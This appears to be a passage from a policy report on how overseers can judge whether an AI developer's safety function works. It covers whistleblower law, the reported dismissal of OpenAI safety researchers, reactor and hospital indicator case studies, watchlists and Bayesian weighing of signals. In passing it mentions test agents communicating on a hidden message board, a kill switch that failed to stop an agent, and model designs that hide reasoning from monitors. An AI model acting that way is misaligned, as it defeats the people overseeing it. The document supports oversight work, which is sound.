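AI safety staff are likely to have similar doubts about formal channels. A tester can easily report that eight tasks crashed, but would find it much harder to report that the head of safety seems to give in to the launch manager more readily than she used to. An overseer could set aside a few hours each week for staff to mention such worries without starting a case. It would have to explain beforehand what would oblige it to act, such as an immediate danger. If it promises only to listen and then opens an inquiry, staff will probably stop coming.

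### What whistleblower law protects

Kodama and Chen recommend that staff consult a lawyer before reporting a concern, even internally, to make sure the law protects the disclosure. Legal protection often depends on who receives the information.

California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees in the state whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

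Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send anyone who files a report a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An overseer can ask for the last four of these quarterly disclosures and any minutes that show what the directors did about them.

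An older California law protects employees in any job who report a breach of any law to the government or to someone in the company who can investigate. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the older law also protects employees who report that a large developer broke its framework. The tester in the invented release could report that the company had skipped the safeguards it promised for scores above 50%, without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

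The EU's AI Office has an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection under the Whistleblowing Directive. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised not to dismiss, demote or sue anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. An engineer in San Francisco could use the European tool, but would probably have to rely on that promise and on American law for protection if the company found out.

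The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give federal protection to people who report serious AI dangers or security weaknesses to the authorities, to Congress or inside their company, even if the company had not broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The proposal will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

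These laws leave gaps. SB 53 protects employees, so contractors who test models may not be covered. An engineer who notices a danger but has no responsibility for risk may be protected only if they can identify a law that was broken. State law also gives little protection to staff who work outside the state.

The law seldom protects people who talk to outside evaluators, and this is the gap that matters most to those evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. The auditors that companies will hire under the White House Accord are also private organisations.

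Bullock doubts that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups. This is a reasonable concern because almost anyone can found such a group, and a rival could use one to collect trade secrets. As a narrower solution, the developer could promise in its contract with an evaluator not to punish staff for talking to that evaluator about safety. The promise should cover every employee, not only those the company has approved.

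### The OpenAI dismissals

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

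Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the events that led to the dismissals. The three researchers had objected inside OpenAI to possible new designs that would make models harder to understand or control. Reasoning models write out much of their thinking, and safety staff read it to catch misbehaviour. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

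On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

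OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement to NPR, whose article KJZZ carries, it added that they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with one outside group. In a statement on 9 October, printed in full by The Indian Express (2026), the company refers to "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers had not described in their own letter. It denies that its decisions were related to raising concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for its decisions.

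The researchers say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and have never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

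Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for earlier work, and says she asked the company nearly a year ago to revoke it. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

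On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had followed "the working norms of the time". They also warned that staff who have seen what happened to someone who spoke may stay silent, which is usually called a chilling effect. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but former colleagues might confide in him.

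The dismissals can have a chilling effect even if OpenAI did not retaliate. If all three researchers broke a serious rule, their colleagues still don't know which rule or how, so a cautious employee will avoid anything that resembles what the three did. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the clarity of those rules a key early test. OpenAI could publish the rules without revealing anything about the three cases.

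### What an overseer could establish without taking sides

An overseer cannot see into the minds of the people who decided on the dismissals, but it can check much of what each side has claimed:

| Claim | Record to ask for | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had specific reasons | The investigators' report and the written decision | Whether the company had identified particular breaches before it acted |
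| Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The authorisation | Whether his conversations stayed within it |
| Talking to METR was Korbak's job | His instructions as technical contact | What he could share, and through which channels |
| Wang had asked to lose access to the inbox | Her request and her report of the opened email | Whether their dates fit her account |
| The policies were clear | The policies, with dates, and training records | Whether staff could have known that they were breaking a rule |

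OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the details, such as privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but neither would prevent it from sharing those details with a board committee in confidence. The overseer should also check whether the researchers have been told the specific accusations and had a chance to answer them.

The disappearing messages can't be recovered, so neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether the researchers shared secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so the overseer should find out how many other employees used them for work and what happened to those employees. A developer could avoid the same dispute in future by giving staff an approved channel to evaluators that keeps every message, and letting an independent custodian hold the records.

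Comparable cases could help the overseer judge whether OpenAI treated the three like other employees. Wang estimated, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that roughly 8–10% of staff at leading developers had signed a petition for pacing. If one employee in ten is that outspoken, the chance that three employees picked at random would all be that outspoken is one in a thousand. But this calculation overstates the case against OpenAI, because the company was investigating a suspected leak to a safety researcher, and employees who talk to safety researchers tend to worry about safety.

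A fairer comparison would cover everyone who broke similar rules in similarly serious ways, including those who shared information with a supplier or a friend at another company. Suppose there were 24 such people over two years, and six of them had openly raised safety concerns. If the company dismissed three of the 24 and all three were among those six, chance alone would produce that pattern about 1% of the time. The company would then have to explain what made those three cases worse.

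Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, also claims that the company used a pretext to fire him after he took security concerns to the board. He says OpenAI told him explicitly which action led to his dismissal. If so, the company has given a specific reason before, and an overseer could ask why it didn't this time.

The overseer can also look for changes in behaviour after the dismissals. Suppose the internal channel received 12 reports in the quarter before and five in the quarter after. With 17 reports in total, a fall at least that large would happen about 7% of the time even if staff were just as willing to report as before. If the channel received 24 reports in the two quarters before and ten in the two quarters after, the chance would be only about 1%.

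Contact with evaluators is harder to interpret because employees had unusual reasons to talk to METR during the Hugging Face investigation, so their contact would have fallen after August anyway. The overseer could instead count how often staff on teams that had no part in the investigation approached an evaluator without a manager arranging it.

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The terms on informal contact are less reassuring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that Transluce, like Apollo, can talk only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved. An employee who has read about the dismissals may well hesitate to ask for approval.

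Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also alleged in their letter that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from the same group's leader on 31 August.

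If this account is accurate, executives accepted weaker monitoring to protect a schedule, and the breach looks less like simple negligence than OpenAI's own timeline suggests. But the public has the story only at third hand, and the executives may have had a better answer than the one in the letter. An overseer should ask for the original warnings, the replies and any later decision about monitoring. It can do so as part of its review of the breach, without asking anyone to identify the two employees.

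### Reading a resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and criticised its safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic. According to *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* in Tom's Hardware, he argued that the company mostly fixes problems after they appear, and that AI developers need people with safety experience in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

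A critic's former position determines what they could have seen. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 launches. He should know a great deal about how OpenAI's reports were written and who asked for changes, but he is a less obvious authority on how well its engineers had secured a particular test environment.

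Specific claims are more useful than general ones because an overseer can check them. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors or keeping the financial system stable. Personnel records would show whether OpenAI employs such people and whether any work on safety. If there are none, Robinson is right about the gap in experience, although OpenAI could have learned from those industries in other ways.

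Robinson's broader claim that OpenAI reacts to problems instead of preventing them is a judgement. An overseer could test it by listing the last twenty safeguards the company introduced and checking how many came before an incident they might have prevented. Robinson also cited a recent case where a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. The company should have a record of that failure and of any earlier tests of the switch.

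An overseer may make the best use of a resignation by asking the person something their essay does not cover. In Robinson's case, the overseer should ask whether anyone ever wanted him to soften or remove a finding from one of the 12 reports. If he named a report, the overseer could compare its drafts to check his answer instead of relying on his word.

Grievances and shareholdings can skew any former employee's account. Robinson had helped build the safety system he was criticising, which makes his account somewhat more credible, although criticising it could also help him distance himself from its failures.

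Joshua Achiam, who worked with Robinson at OpenAI, called him sober and thoughtful and said he did not approach the work ideologically. Achiam also agreed that AI safety had not adopted enough professional practice from other fields. His comments are better support than praise from the company's regular critics, who would probably have welcomed almost any such essay, but they don't confirm particular events inside OpenAI.

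The overseer should also compare the number of resignations with the number it would normally expect. For example, a safety team of 60 people that loses 15% of its staff in an ordinary year loses nine people. If they leave independently, the chance that three or more leave in a given month is about 4%, but the chance that this happens in at least one month of the year is about 39%. A journalist who notices three departures in a month may therefore have found nothing unusual.

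Large developers have grown quickly, so more people will leave even if the departure rate stays the same. The overseer should compare the safety team's departure rate with that of other research teams in the same company and with its own rate in earlier years. It should also look at who left. Losing three people who had each objected to the same release is more worrying than losing three who moved to different cities.

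The overseer should interview everyone who leaves the safety function, because most of them never publish an essay. If it hears only from those who go public, it will mostly learn the views of people who are confident, angry or wealthy enough to do so. It should also ask everyone who leaves whether they signed anything that limits what they can say.

### When few staff report anything

A company can receive few reports because it has few problems or because its staff are afraid to report them. A developer that receives eight safety reports in a year might have ten problems, of which staff report 80%, or 80 problems, of which staff report 10%. In the second case, managers could sincerely believe that the company had few problems and that staff reported most of them.

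To tell these companies apart, an overseer can find problems another way, such as from old test logs, and check how many of them staff had reported. If it finds 20 problems that several employees must have noticed, and staff had reported only three, the reporting rate is about 15%. Eight reports would then suggest that the company had more than fifty problems. This estimate is rough because staff may be more willing to report the kinds of problems that show up in logs than problems with a manager's behaviour.

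The subjects of the reports also help show whether staff feel free to speak. In the hospitals that Martin and colleagues studied, staff were fairly comfortable reporting a wrong dose but not a colleague's conduct. Eight reports about broken software are therefore weak evidence that a developer's staff feel free to speak. Two reports that challenge an executive's decision are better evidence, especially if the people who made them still work there and have since been promoted.

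An overseer can also compare the internal channel with outside ones. If staff report nothing internally but often write to a regulator or an evaluator, they probably don't trust their managers. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a combined, anonymised summary each year of the reports received from risk staff under SB 53. A board committee may not be able to tell from the summary how many reports concern its own company, but it can ask former employees whether they used the state's channel and why.

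If reports increase in the months after an overseer first protects a source, staff may have begun to trust the overseer, so the increase is not necessarily a bad sign.

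## Choosing early-warning indicators and testing them

An early-warning indicator is a sign that people follow over time because they expect it to worsen before a serious failure. An overseer that counts staff reports every quarter is already using one. Indicators take less work than interviews or a full reconstruction of a decision, so an overseer can check them every month and use them to choose where to look next. But somebody still has to notice a change and ask about it. At one American reactor, several signs got worse and stayed that way for about three years while the plant kept its good ratings.

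### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the reactor's cooling water there, and it wasn't designed to withstand the pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, calls the corrosion the most serious safety problem in the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

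In April 2000 the NRC began giving plants colour-coded ratings based on its own inspections and on figures the owners reported. Davis-Besse received only green, the best colour. Because the NRC considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, it made fewer inspections and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely that anyone would find evidence to change the plant's rating.

GAO and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describe what people at the plant could see in the meantime:

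| Sign | Usual level | Later level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage of cooling water | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons after repairs in 1999 | The NRC did not press the matter, because its limit was 1 gallon |
| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | FirstEnergy made it routine maintenance |
| Replacing clogged filters on radiation monitors | Monthly | Anything from daily to every two weeks | FirstEnergy tried to fix the problem and failed |
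| Rust on those filters | None recorded | Present from May 1999 | FirstEnergy promised a thorough search for the source, but apparently made only routine inspections |

The leakage had risen to as much as 0.8 gallons a minute in 1998, mostly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve, NRC inspectors concluded that its efforts had been effective. Leakage was much lower than in 1998 but still at least twice as high as in 1997. The NRC compared it with the legal limit and the 1998 level, and both comparisons were reassuring.

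An NRC supervisor mentioned the signs repeatedly in his daily logbook over about three years, but each had a plausible explanation, and nobody at the NRC considered them all together. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Important details also disappeared from summaries. In April 2000, plant staff reported about 15 gallons of deposits on the vessel's lid, attached photographs, and noted that the deposits were red-brown, a sign of corroding steel. The following year, an NRC team choosing problems to examine saw a one-line description that left out the colour and quantity, and didn't select the problem. The plant's own auditors praised the cleaning of the lid after reading the paperwork, without looking at the lid or the video of it. In 2000, the plant disbanded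 its independent safety engineering group and gave its work to the department that carried out this audit.

These signs are easier to interpret now than they were then. Plant staff wrote thousands of problem reports a year, and FirstEnergy said it was unclear whether the signs could have led it to the hole in time. The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. A laboratory had attributed the rust to a very small steam leak almost three years before anyone found the hole, which supports the task force's conclusion.

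The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Several concerned the kinds of sign that inspectors had overlooked. The task force wanted inspectors to have guidance on problems that a plant leaves unresolved for years, modifications it keeps postponing, tasks its staff keep repeating, and schedules that limit repair work. The NRC also required more thorough examinations of vessel lids and trained its inspectors to recognise corrosion.

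GAO thought these changes did too little to help the NRC notice a gradual decline in safety, and recommended that it develop better ways to do so. The NRC disagreed, but it did make safety culture a condition of reopening Davis-Besse, and kept the plant closed until March 2004. It then required annual independent assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years. By 2011 its inspectors were also looking for faults with a common cause across all plants, using the tags described earlier.

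### Building a watchlist

An overseer of an AI developer can build a list of indicators in five steps. Suppose the overseer worries that launch dates leave the safety team too little time.

1. Start from a way the safety function could fail, and work out what would change first. Here, the team would probably get less time with the final model well before it missed a serious danger.
2. Record the normal level, using a period before any known trouble. Over the last eight releases, say, the team had the final model for between 14 and 22 days before launch.
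3. Write down beforehand what change would prompt a question, and who would have to answer it. The overseer might decide to ask the head of safety about any release that allows fewer than 12 days.
4. Record each question, the answer, and whether the overseer learned anything from it.
5. Once a year, retire the indicators that never inform.

In the invented release described earlier, the final model arrived on 11 March for a launch on 20 March. This indicator would have prompted a question nine days before the launch, when the company could still have postponed it. The tester did not ask for more time until 17 March.

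Writing down the trigger beforehand matters because people get used to gradual change. If a team's time falls from 18 days to 15, then 12, then nine, each cut looks small compared with the previous level. The trigger should also be set relative to the developer's normal level, so that a large change prompts a question even if it breaks no rule. At Davis-Besse, leakage never reached the limit of 1 gallon per minute, but a rule to ask why whenever leakage doubled would have been triggered years before anyone found the hole.

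Each indicator will sometimes cross its trigger by chance. If an overseer checks ten unrelated indicators every month, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm in about 40% of months (1 − 0.95^10). That adds up to about six false alarms a year, which is manageable if each leads to a short question but not if each leads to a formal inquiry. Fifty indicators would produce about 30 a year, and the overseer's staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

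Organisations find it much easier to add indicators than to remove them. Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *Beyond metrics?*, interviewed 107 senior people involved in quality and safety in England's National Health Service (NHS). A nursing director complained that the usual response to a problem was to invent another measure without stopping any of the old ones. An infection-control manager liked dashboards but feared that their own had grown so large that something would get lost in it.

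If an overseer has asked six questions because of an indicator and learned nothing, they can easily decide to drop it. An indicator that has never moved is harder to judge, because it may track a rare problem. The overseer can test it against a known problem in the company's past by checking whether it would have moved in time. If not, the overseer should change the trigger or drop the indicator.

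### Ten indicators for an AI developer

The indicators below follow from the five criteria for a working safety function and from the failures at Davis-Besse. Each has at least one innocent explanation, and a developer could make each look good without improving its safety processes.

| Indicator | What it may warn of | Innocent explanation | How to manage it for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior safety post stays vacant | Nobody has the standing to object to a launch | Few people are qualified | Appoint an acting head without the power to stop a release |
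| Safety staff get less time with the final model | Launch dates are overriding the tests | Faster tests, or a minor update | Hand over an early version and call it final |
| Exceptions to the same rule keep recurring | The rule no longer applies in practice | The rule was badly written | Relax the rule so that nobody needs an exception |
| Answers to the overseer arrive later | Disorder, or reluctance to disclose | The overseer is asking more or harder questions | Reply promptly without answering |
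| The safety lead moves down the reporting line | The safety function is losing authority | Every department gained a layer of management | Keep the lead's place on the chart but stop inviting them to meetings |
| Safety testing gets a smaller share of computing power | The team is overloaded | One very large training run distorts the share | Count product work as safety work |
| Safety repairs are overdue | The company is putting cost or speed first | More urgent problems came up | Close the old entry and open a new one |
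| Staff keep repeating the same workaround | Nobody is looking for the cause | Better monitoring catches more cases | Make the workaround routine and stop recording it |
| Fewer written objections come from safety staff | Staff are afraid or have given up | Teams now settle problems earlier | Encourage objections to trivial things |
| More people leave the safety team than other research teams | Staff have lost confidence in the company | A competitor is hiring safety researchers | Transfer unhappy staff before they resign |

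The overseer can often rule out an innocent explanation by making one more comparison. Suppose the developer used to answer questions within five working days and now takes 12. If the delay affects every kind of question, the company is probably busy. If it still answers technical questions within five days but takes 20 to say who approved a launch, the overseer should ask for the approval records first. If the safety lead now reports to someone two steps below the chief executive, the overseer should check whether the heads of research and product moved down too.

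The hardest indicators to fake are based on records the company keeps for other reasons. Engineers need accurate access logs and computing logs to do their work, so a manager who wanted to falsify them would have to involve several people. The overseer can check that safety staff tested the version the company released by comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files. The number of written objections is much easier to manipulate, so the overseer should read a few of them as well as counting them.

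The developer supplies the data, so it will need to know roughly what the overseer is watching. The overseer can still keep the exact triggers secret and replace two or three indicators each year. Most of the list should stay the same, because a new indicator has no history.

An overseer should also monitor its own staffing and visits. The NRC's senior project engineer post for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year starting in June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. The second vacancy covered the shutdown in which plant staff photographed the deposits on the reactor vessel's lid. If an overseer's posts stay empty or its visits get shorter, a lack of warnings on its watchlist is less reassuring.

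### Whether risk scores predicted hospital inspections

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) tried something similar on a much larger scale. It regulates more than 30,000 providers of health and social care with about 1,400 inspectors, so it wanted to use statistics to decide where to send them. In 2013 it introduced a tool called Intelligent Monitoring, which combined about 150 indicators for each NHS hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). The indicators included death rates, waiting times, reports from whistleblowers, and the proportion of staff vaccinated against flu.

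The tool scored each indicator 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. It then divided the trust's total score by the highest possible total. Trusts that scored 7% or more went into the highest of six risk bands.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, checked these scores against the ratings that large teams of inspectors gave after visiting the hospitals. They covered 103 inspections of 90 trusts, just over half of all the trusts in England. Following the CQC's own method, they treated the top three bands as high risk and the bottom three as low risk:

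| Risk before the inspection | Performing well | Performing poorly | Share performing poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (50 inspections) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low (53 inspections) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The tool was right in 49 of 103 cases (47.6%). Predicting a poor result every time would have been right in about 80% of cases.

The tool was slightly better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 13 trusts as Inadequate, the lowest rating, and six of these had been in the highest risk band. Of the trusts in that band, 22% were rated Inadequate, compared with 9% of the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The tool might help inspectors decide where to go first, but if they had visited only the highest band, they would have missed seven of the 13.

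Griffiths and colleagues could not establish why the tool failed. The inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, or inspectors may have been judging things that no indicator measured. The CQC may also have used other information to decide which trusts to inspect early, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was. The tool also gave every indicator the same weight, which was probably a weakness. With 150 indicators, the worst possible score on one added only 0.7 percentage points to the total, so a trust with alarming whistleblower reports and nothing else wrong would have stayed in the lowest risk band.

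Weighting the indicators better did not solve the problem. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, used statistical models to find the combination of indicators that best matched the inspectors' ratings, with complete data on 57 indicators for 120 trusts. A model fitted to the half that the CQC inspected first matched every rating in that half, but it predicted only 24% of the ratings in the other half correctly, one percentage point better than chance.

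With almost as many indicators as trusts, the model could fit chance patterns in the first half perfectly and still not generalize. The scoring also discarded much of the information. On the safety indicators, 94% of scores were "no evidence of risk", although inspectors found that trusts differed considerably. A trust could be just below the threshold on every indicator and appear to have no risk. Allen and colleagues recommend that regulators test whether indicators are predictive when first choosing them, and collect figures for individual hospitals and departments, because an average can hide a bad one.

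Patients' comments were more useful. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) combined comments from Facebook, Twitter and an NHS website into an average score for the 90 days before each inspection. Of the 80 hospitals with the lowest scores, 70 (87.5%) later received one of the two poor ratings, compared with 72% of hospitals chosen at random. But 16 of the 30 hospitals rated Inadequate were not among those 80, so an inspector who relied on the comments alone would have missed more than half of the worst hospitals.

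The main lesson for an AI overseer is to keep indicators separate rather than add them up. An overseer can inspect every large developer because there are so few, so it needs indicators to help it choose which teams, models and decisions to examine, rather than to rank companies. A sharp change in one indicator is more useful for that than a small change in a total.

### What counting leaves out

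The NHS leaders whom Martin and colleagues interviewed in 2011 knew that figures could hide serious problems, and they wanted to use remarks, complaints and worries as well. They had trouble deciding which ones to take seriously. Most used one of three methods, each of which can lose something important:

- They waited until several people had raised the same problem. This filters out ordinary grumbling, but also the one person who has not yet got used to bad care.
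- They checked remarks against the figures. This catches mistakes, but a manager who believes only what the figures confirm will learn little from the remarks.
- They used patients' stories to persuade colleagues of something the figures had already shown. The stories can be very persuasive, but nobody learns about a new problem this way.

Some leaders also collected comments more systematically. One organisation chose patients at random and invited them to meet two executives. This reaches people who would never complain, but if managers choose the topics beforehand, they may miss problems they had not thought of.

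*Beyond metrics?* concludes that soft signals are most useful when they challenge a comfortable view of the organisation, and that turning them into counts can destroy much of this value. One NHS employee who worked on quality described visiting a relative in a hospital where the basic care was adequate but the nurses' attitude was appalling. The employee could not point to a particular failure and did not want to complain formally, and the hospital's advice service was defensive. The employee suspected that staff who worked there every day had stopped noticing.

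The success of patients' comments shows that counting is still useful, since many small complaints are good evidence that a hospital or team is likely to be worse than average. But an overseer trying to discover a danger that nobody has thought to measure may have only a single odd remark as evidence.

Suppose one tester at an AI developer tells the overseer that the staff who run hacking tests "don't seem curious about how the model gets its answers". No indicator on the watchlist covers this, and one remark would not be enough to set off a trigger. The overseer could set aside part of each monthly review for remarks that fit no indicator. One member of its team would read them in full and argue for investigating the most worrying one, and the others would decide whether to do so. The others should read the original remark too, because a one-line summary may leave out the detail that matters,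 as it did at Davis-Besse.

The evidence for this approach is limited because the leaders described what they did, but nobody checked whether hospitals that listened more openly were safer. Open conversations also take a lot of time, and their results are hard to compare from year to year. An overseer should therefore use them alongside the watchlist, particularly when every indicator looks good.

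### Testing a watchlist when few failures exist

The CQC had more than a hundred inspection results to test its scores against. An AI overseer will have only a few serious failures, so it could easily find meaningless patterns. Suppose a developer has had five serious incidents, and an indicator with no connection to safety is at a worrying level half the time. The chance that it was at that level before all five incidents is 1 in 32. An overseer that checks ten such indicators has a 27% chance of finding at least one that seems to have predicted all five incidents. With a hundred indicators, the chance is 96%.

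The overseer can get more data by testing indicators against smaller faults, such as a skipped test or a warning that reached the release committee too late. Suppose it rechecks 40 safety decisions chosen at random and finds serious faults in eight. Its indicators had prompted questions about ten of the 40. If the indicators were useless, about two of those ten decisions would be faulty. If five of the ten are faulty, the indicators are probably helping, because chance alone would produce five or more only about 1.5% of the time. Four would be less convincing, because chance alone would produce four or more about 9% of the time.

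The random choice is essential because an overseer that rechecks only the decisions its indicators flag will find some faults and feel that the system works, without ever learning how many it missed elsewhere. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the CQC might do better to inspect every trust in turn or choose trusts at random than to rely on scores that do not work. An AI overseer could reserve a quarter of its rechecks for decisions that no indicator flagged. As with culture surveys, even a good result would show only that the indicators predict ordinary faults.

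An overseer can still use past incidents to check whether an indicator could have worked. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board twice, about a month apart. If an indicator had flagged each recurrence of a known problem, an overseer would have had ten days after the second sighting to ask about it before the tests resumed. To avoid judging the indicator with hindsight, the overseer would also need to know how many other problems recurred at OpenAI that spring without leading to an incident.

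Reorganisations make it harder to say what is normal. A fast-growing developer may merge its safety team with a research group, split it six months later and change everyone's title, so indicators tied to job titles or team names soon lose their meaning. It is better to tie them to tasks that continue under any structure, such as testing the final model, signing the risk assessment and deciding whether to stop the launch. The overseer can record who does each task, how many days they get and how many reporting levels separate them from the chief executive, then keep tracking the same figures after a reorganisation.

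Shares and rates are also more reliable than totals when a developer is growing. If the safety team grows from 40 people to 60 while the number of releases doubles, the total looks better, but there are 25% fewer safety staff per release.

After a large change, the developer may reasonably ask the overseer to set new normal levels. The overseer should agree only after the new arrangement has been working for a few releases, and should keep the old levels next to the new ones for at least a year. Otherwise a company could, intentionally or not, remove every worrying trend from the list by reorganising. Because this can happen even by accident, the overseer should also schedule a few extra interviews and rechecks in the months after any reorganisation that affects the safety team.

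## Combining weak signals and deciding when to act

After a few months of tracing decisions, interviewing staff and following a watchlist, an overseer may have several reasons to worry and no proof. It then has to judge how likely it is that the safety function has failed, and whether that likelihood justifies acting. If it waits for certainty, it may act too late, as US bank supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank. But it will soon lose the developer's cooperation if it treats every odd sign as a scandal.

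### How much a signal should count

The likelihood ratio of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if the safety function has failed than if it works. Here, a safety function has failed if an overseer should not rely on it, whether because of capture, negligence or overload. Suppose that in any year 30% of developers with a failed safety function would have a former employee complain of undue pressure, and 10% of developers with a working one would. The complaint has a likelihood ratio of 3. A signal with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, and one with a ratio below 1 is reassuring.

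People often consider only how well a signal fits the worrying explanation, and not how well it fits the alternative. An angry resignation letter fits a failed safety function very well, but if staff leave well-run developers with similar letters almost as often, the letter's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The overseer combines signals using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. It starts with the probability it would have given before seeing the signals and converts it to odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. It then multiplies the odds by each signal's likelihood ratio and converts the result back to a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

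Nobody has a reliable starting figure for AI developers, so the 20% in the example below is a guess.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an overseer notices that a developer has become slow to answer questions about who approves its releases. A newspaper then reports that managers pressed safety staff to lower a risk rating. A week later a former employee tells the overseer the same story. All the figures here are invented to show the method:

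| Signal | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Slow answers | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Newspaper report | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Former employee's account | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |

The overseer then learns that the former employee was the newspaper's only source. Someone who has told a journalist a story will probably tell an overseer the same story, whether or not it is true. Once the overseer has counted the report, the employee's account is therefore about equally probable whether the story is true or false, so its ratio is close to 1. Counting the story only once brings the probability back to 60%.

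The employee could still provide new evidence. A dated message in which a manager asked for the lower rating would deserve its own likelihood ratio, because it would be hard to produce if the story were false.

Signals can also share a less obvious origin. Three testers may describe the same incident because they all heard about it from one colleague. An overworked legal department can delay answers, documents and interviews at once, and an assessor could mistake the delays for three separate signs of concealment. Assessors can test for this by asking whether an innocent explanation for one signal would also explain the others. Reassuring signals can share an origin too, as when a developer describes one cautious decision in a blog post, a board paper and an interview.

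The overseer also has to look for evidence that the safety function works. Suppose the developer withheld a release that year on the advice of its safety staff. If half of developers with a working safety function would do this in a given year, and a fifth of those with a failed one would, the likelihood ratio for failure is 0.4. The ratio is not lower because a company can also hold back a model to protect its reputation, as OpenAI's decisions of 2026 showed. The odds of failure fall from 1.5 to 0.6, and the probability to 37.5%.

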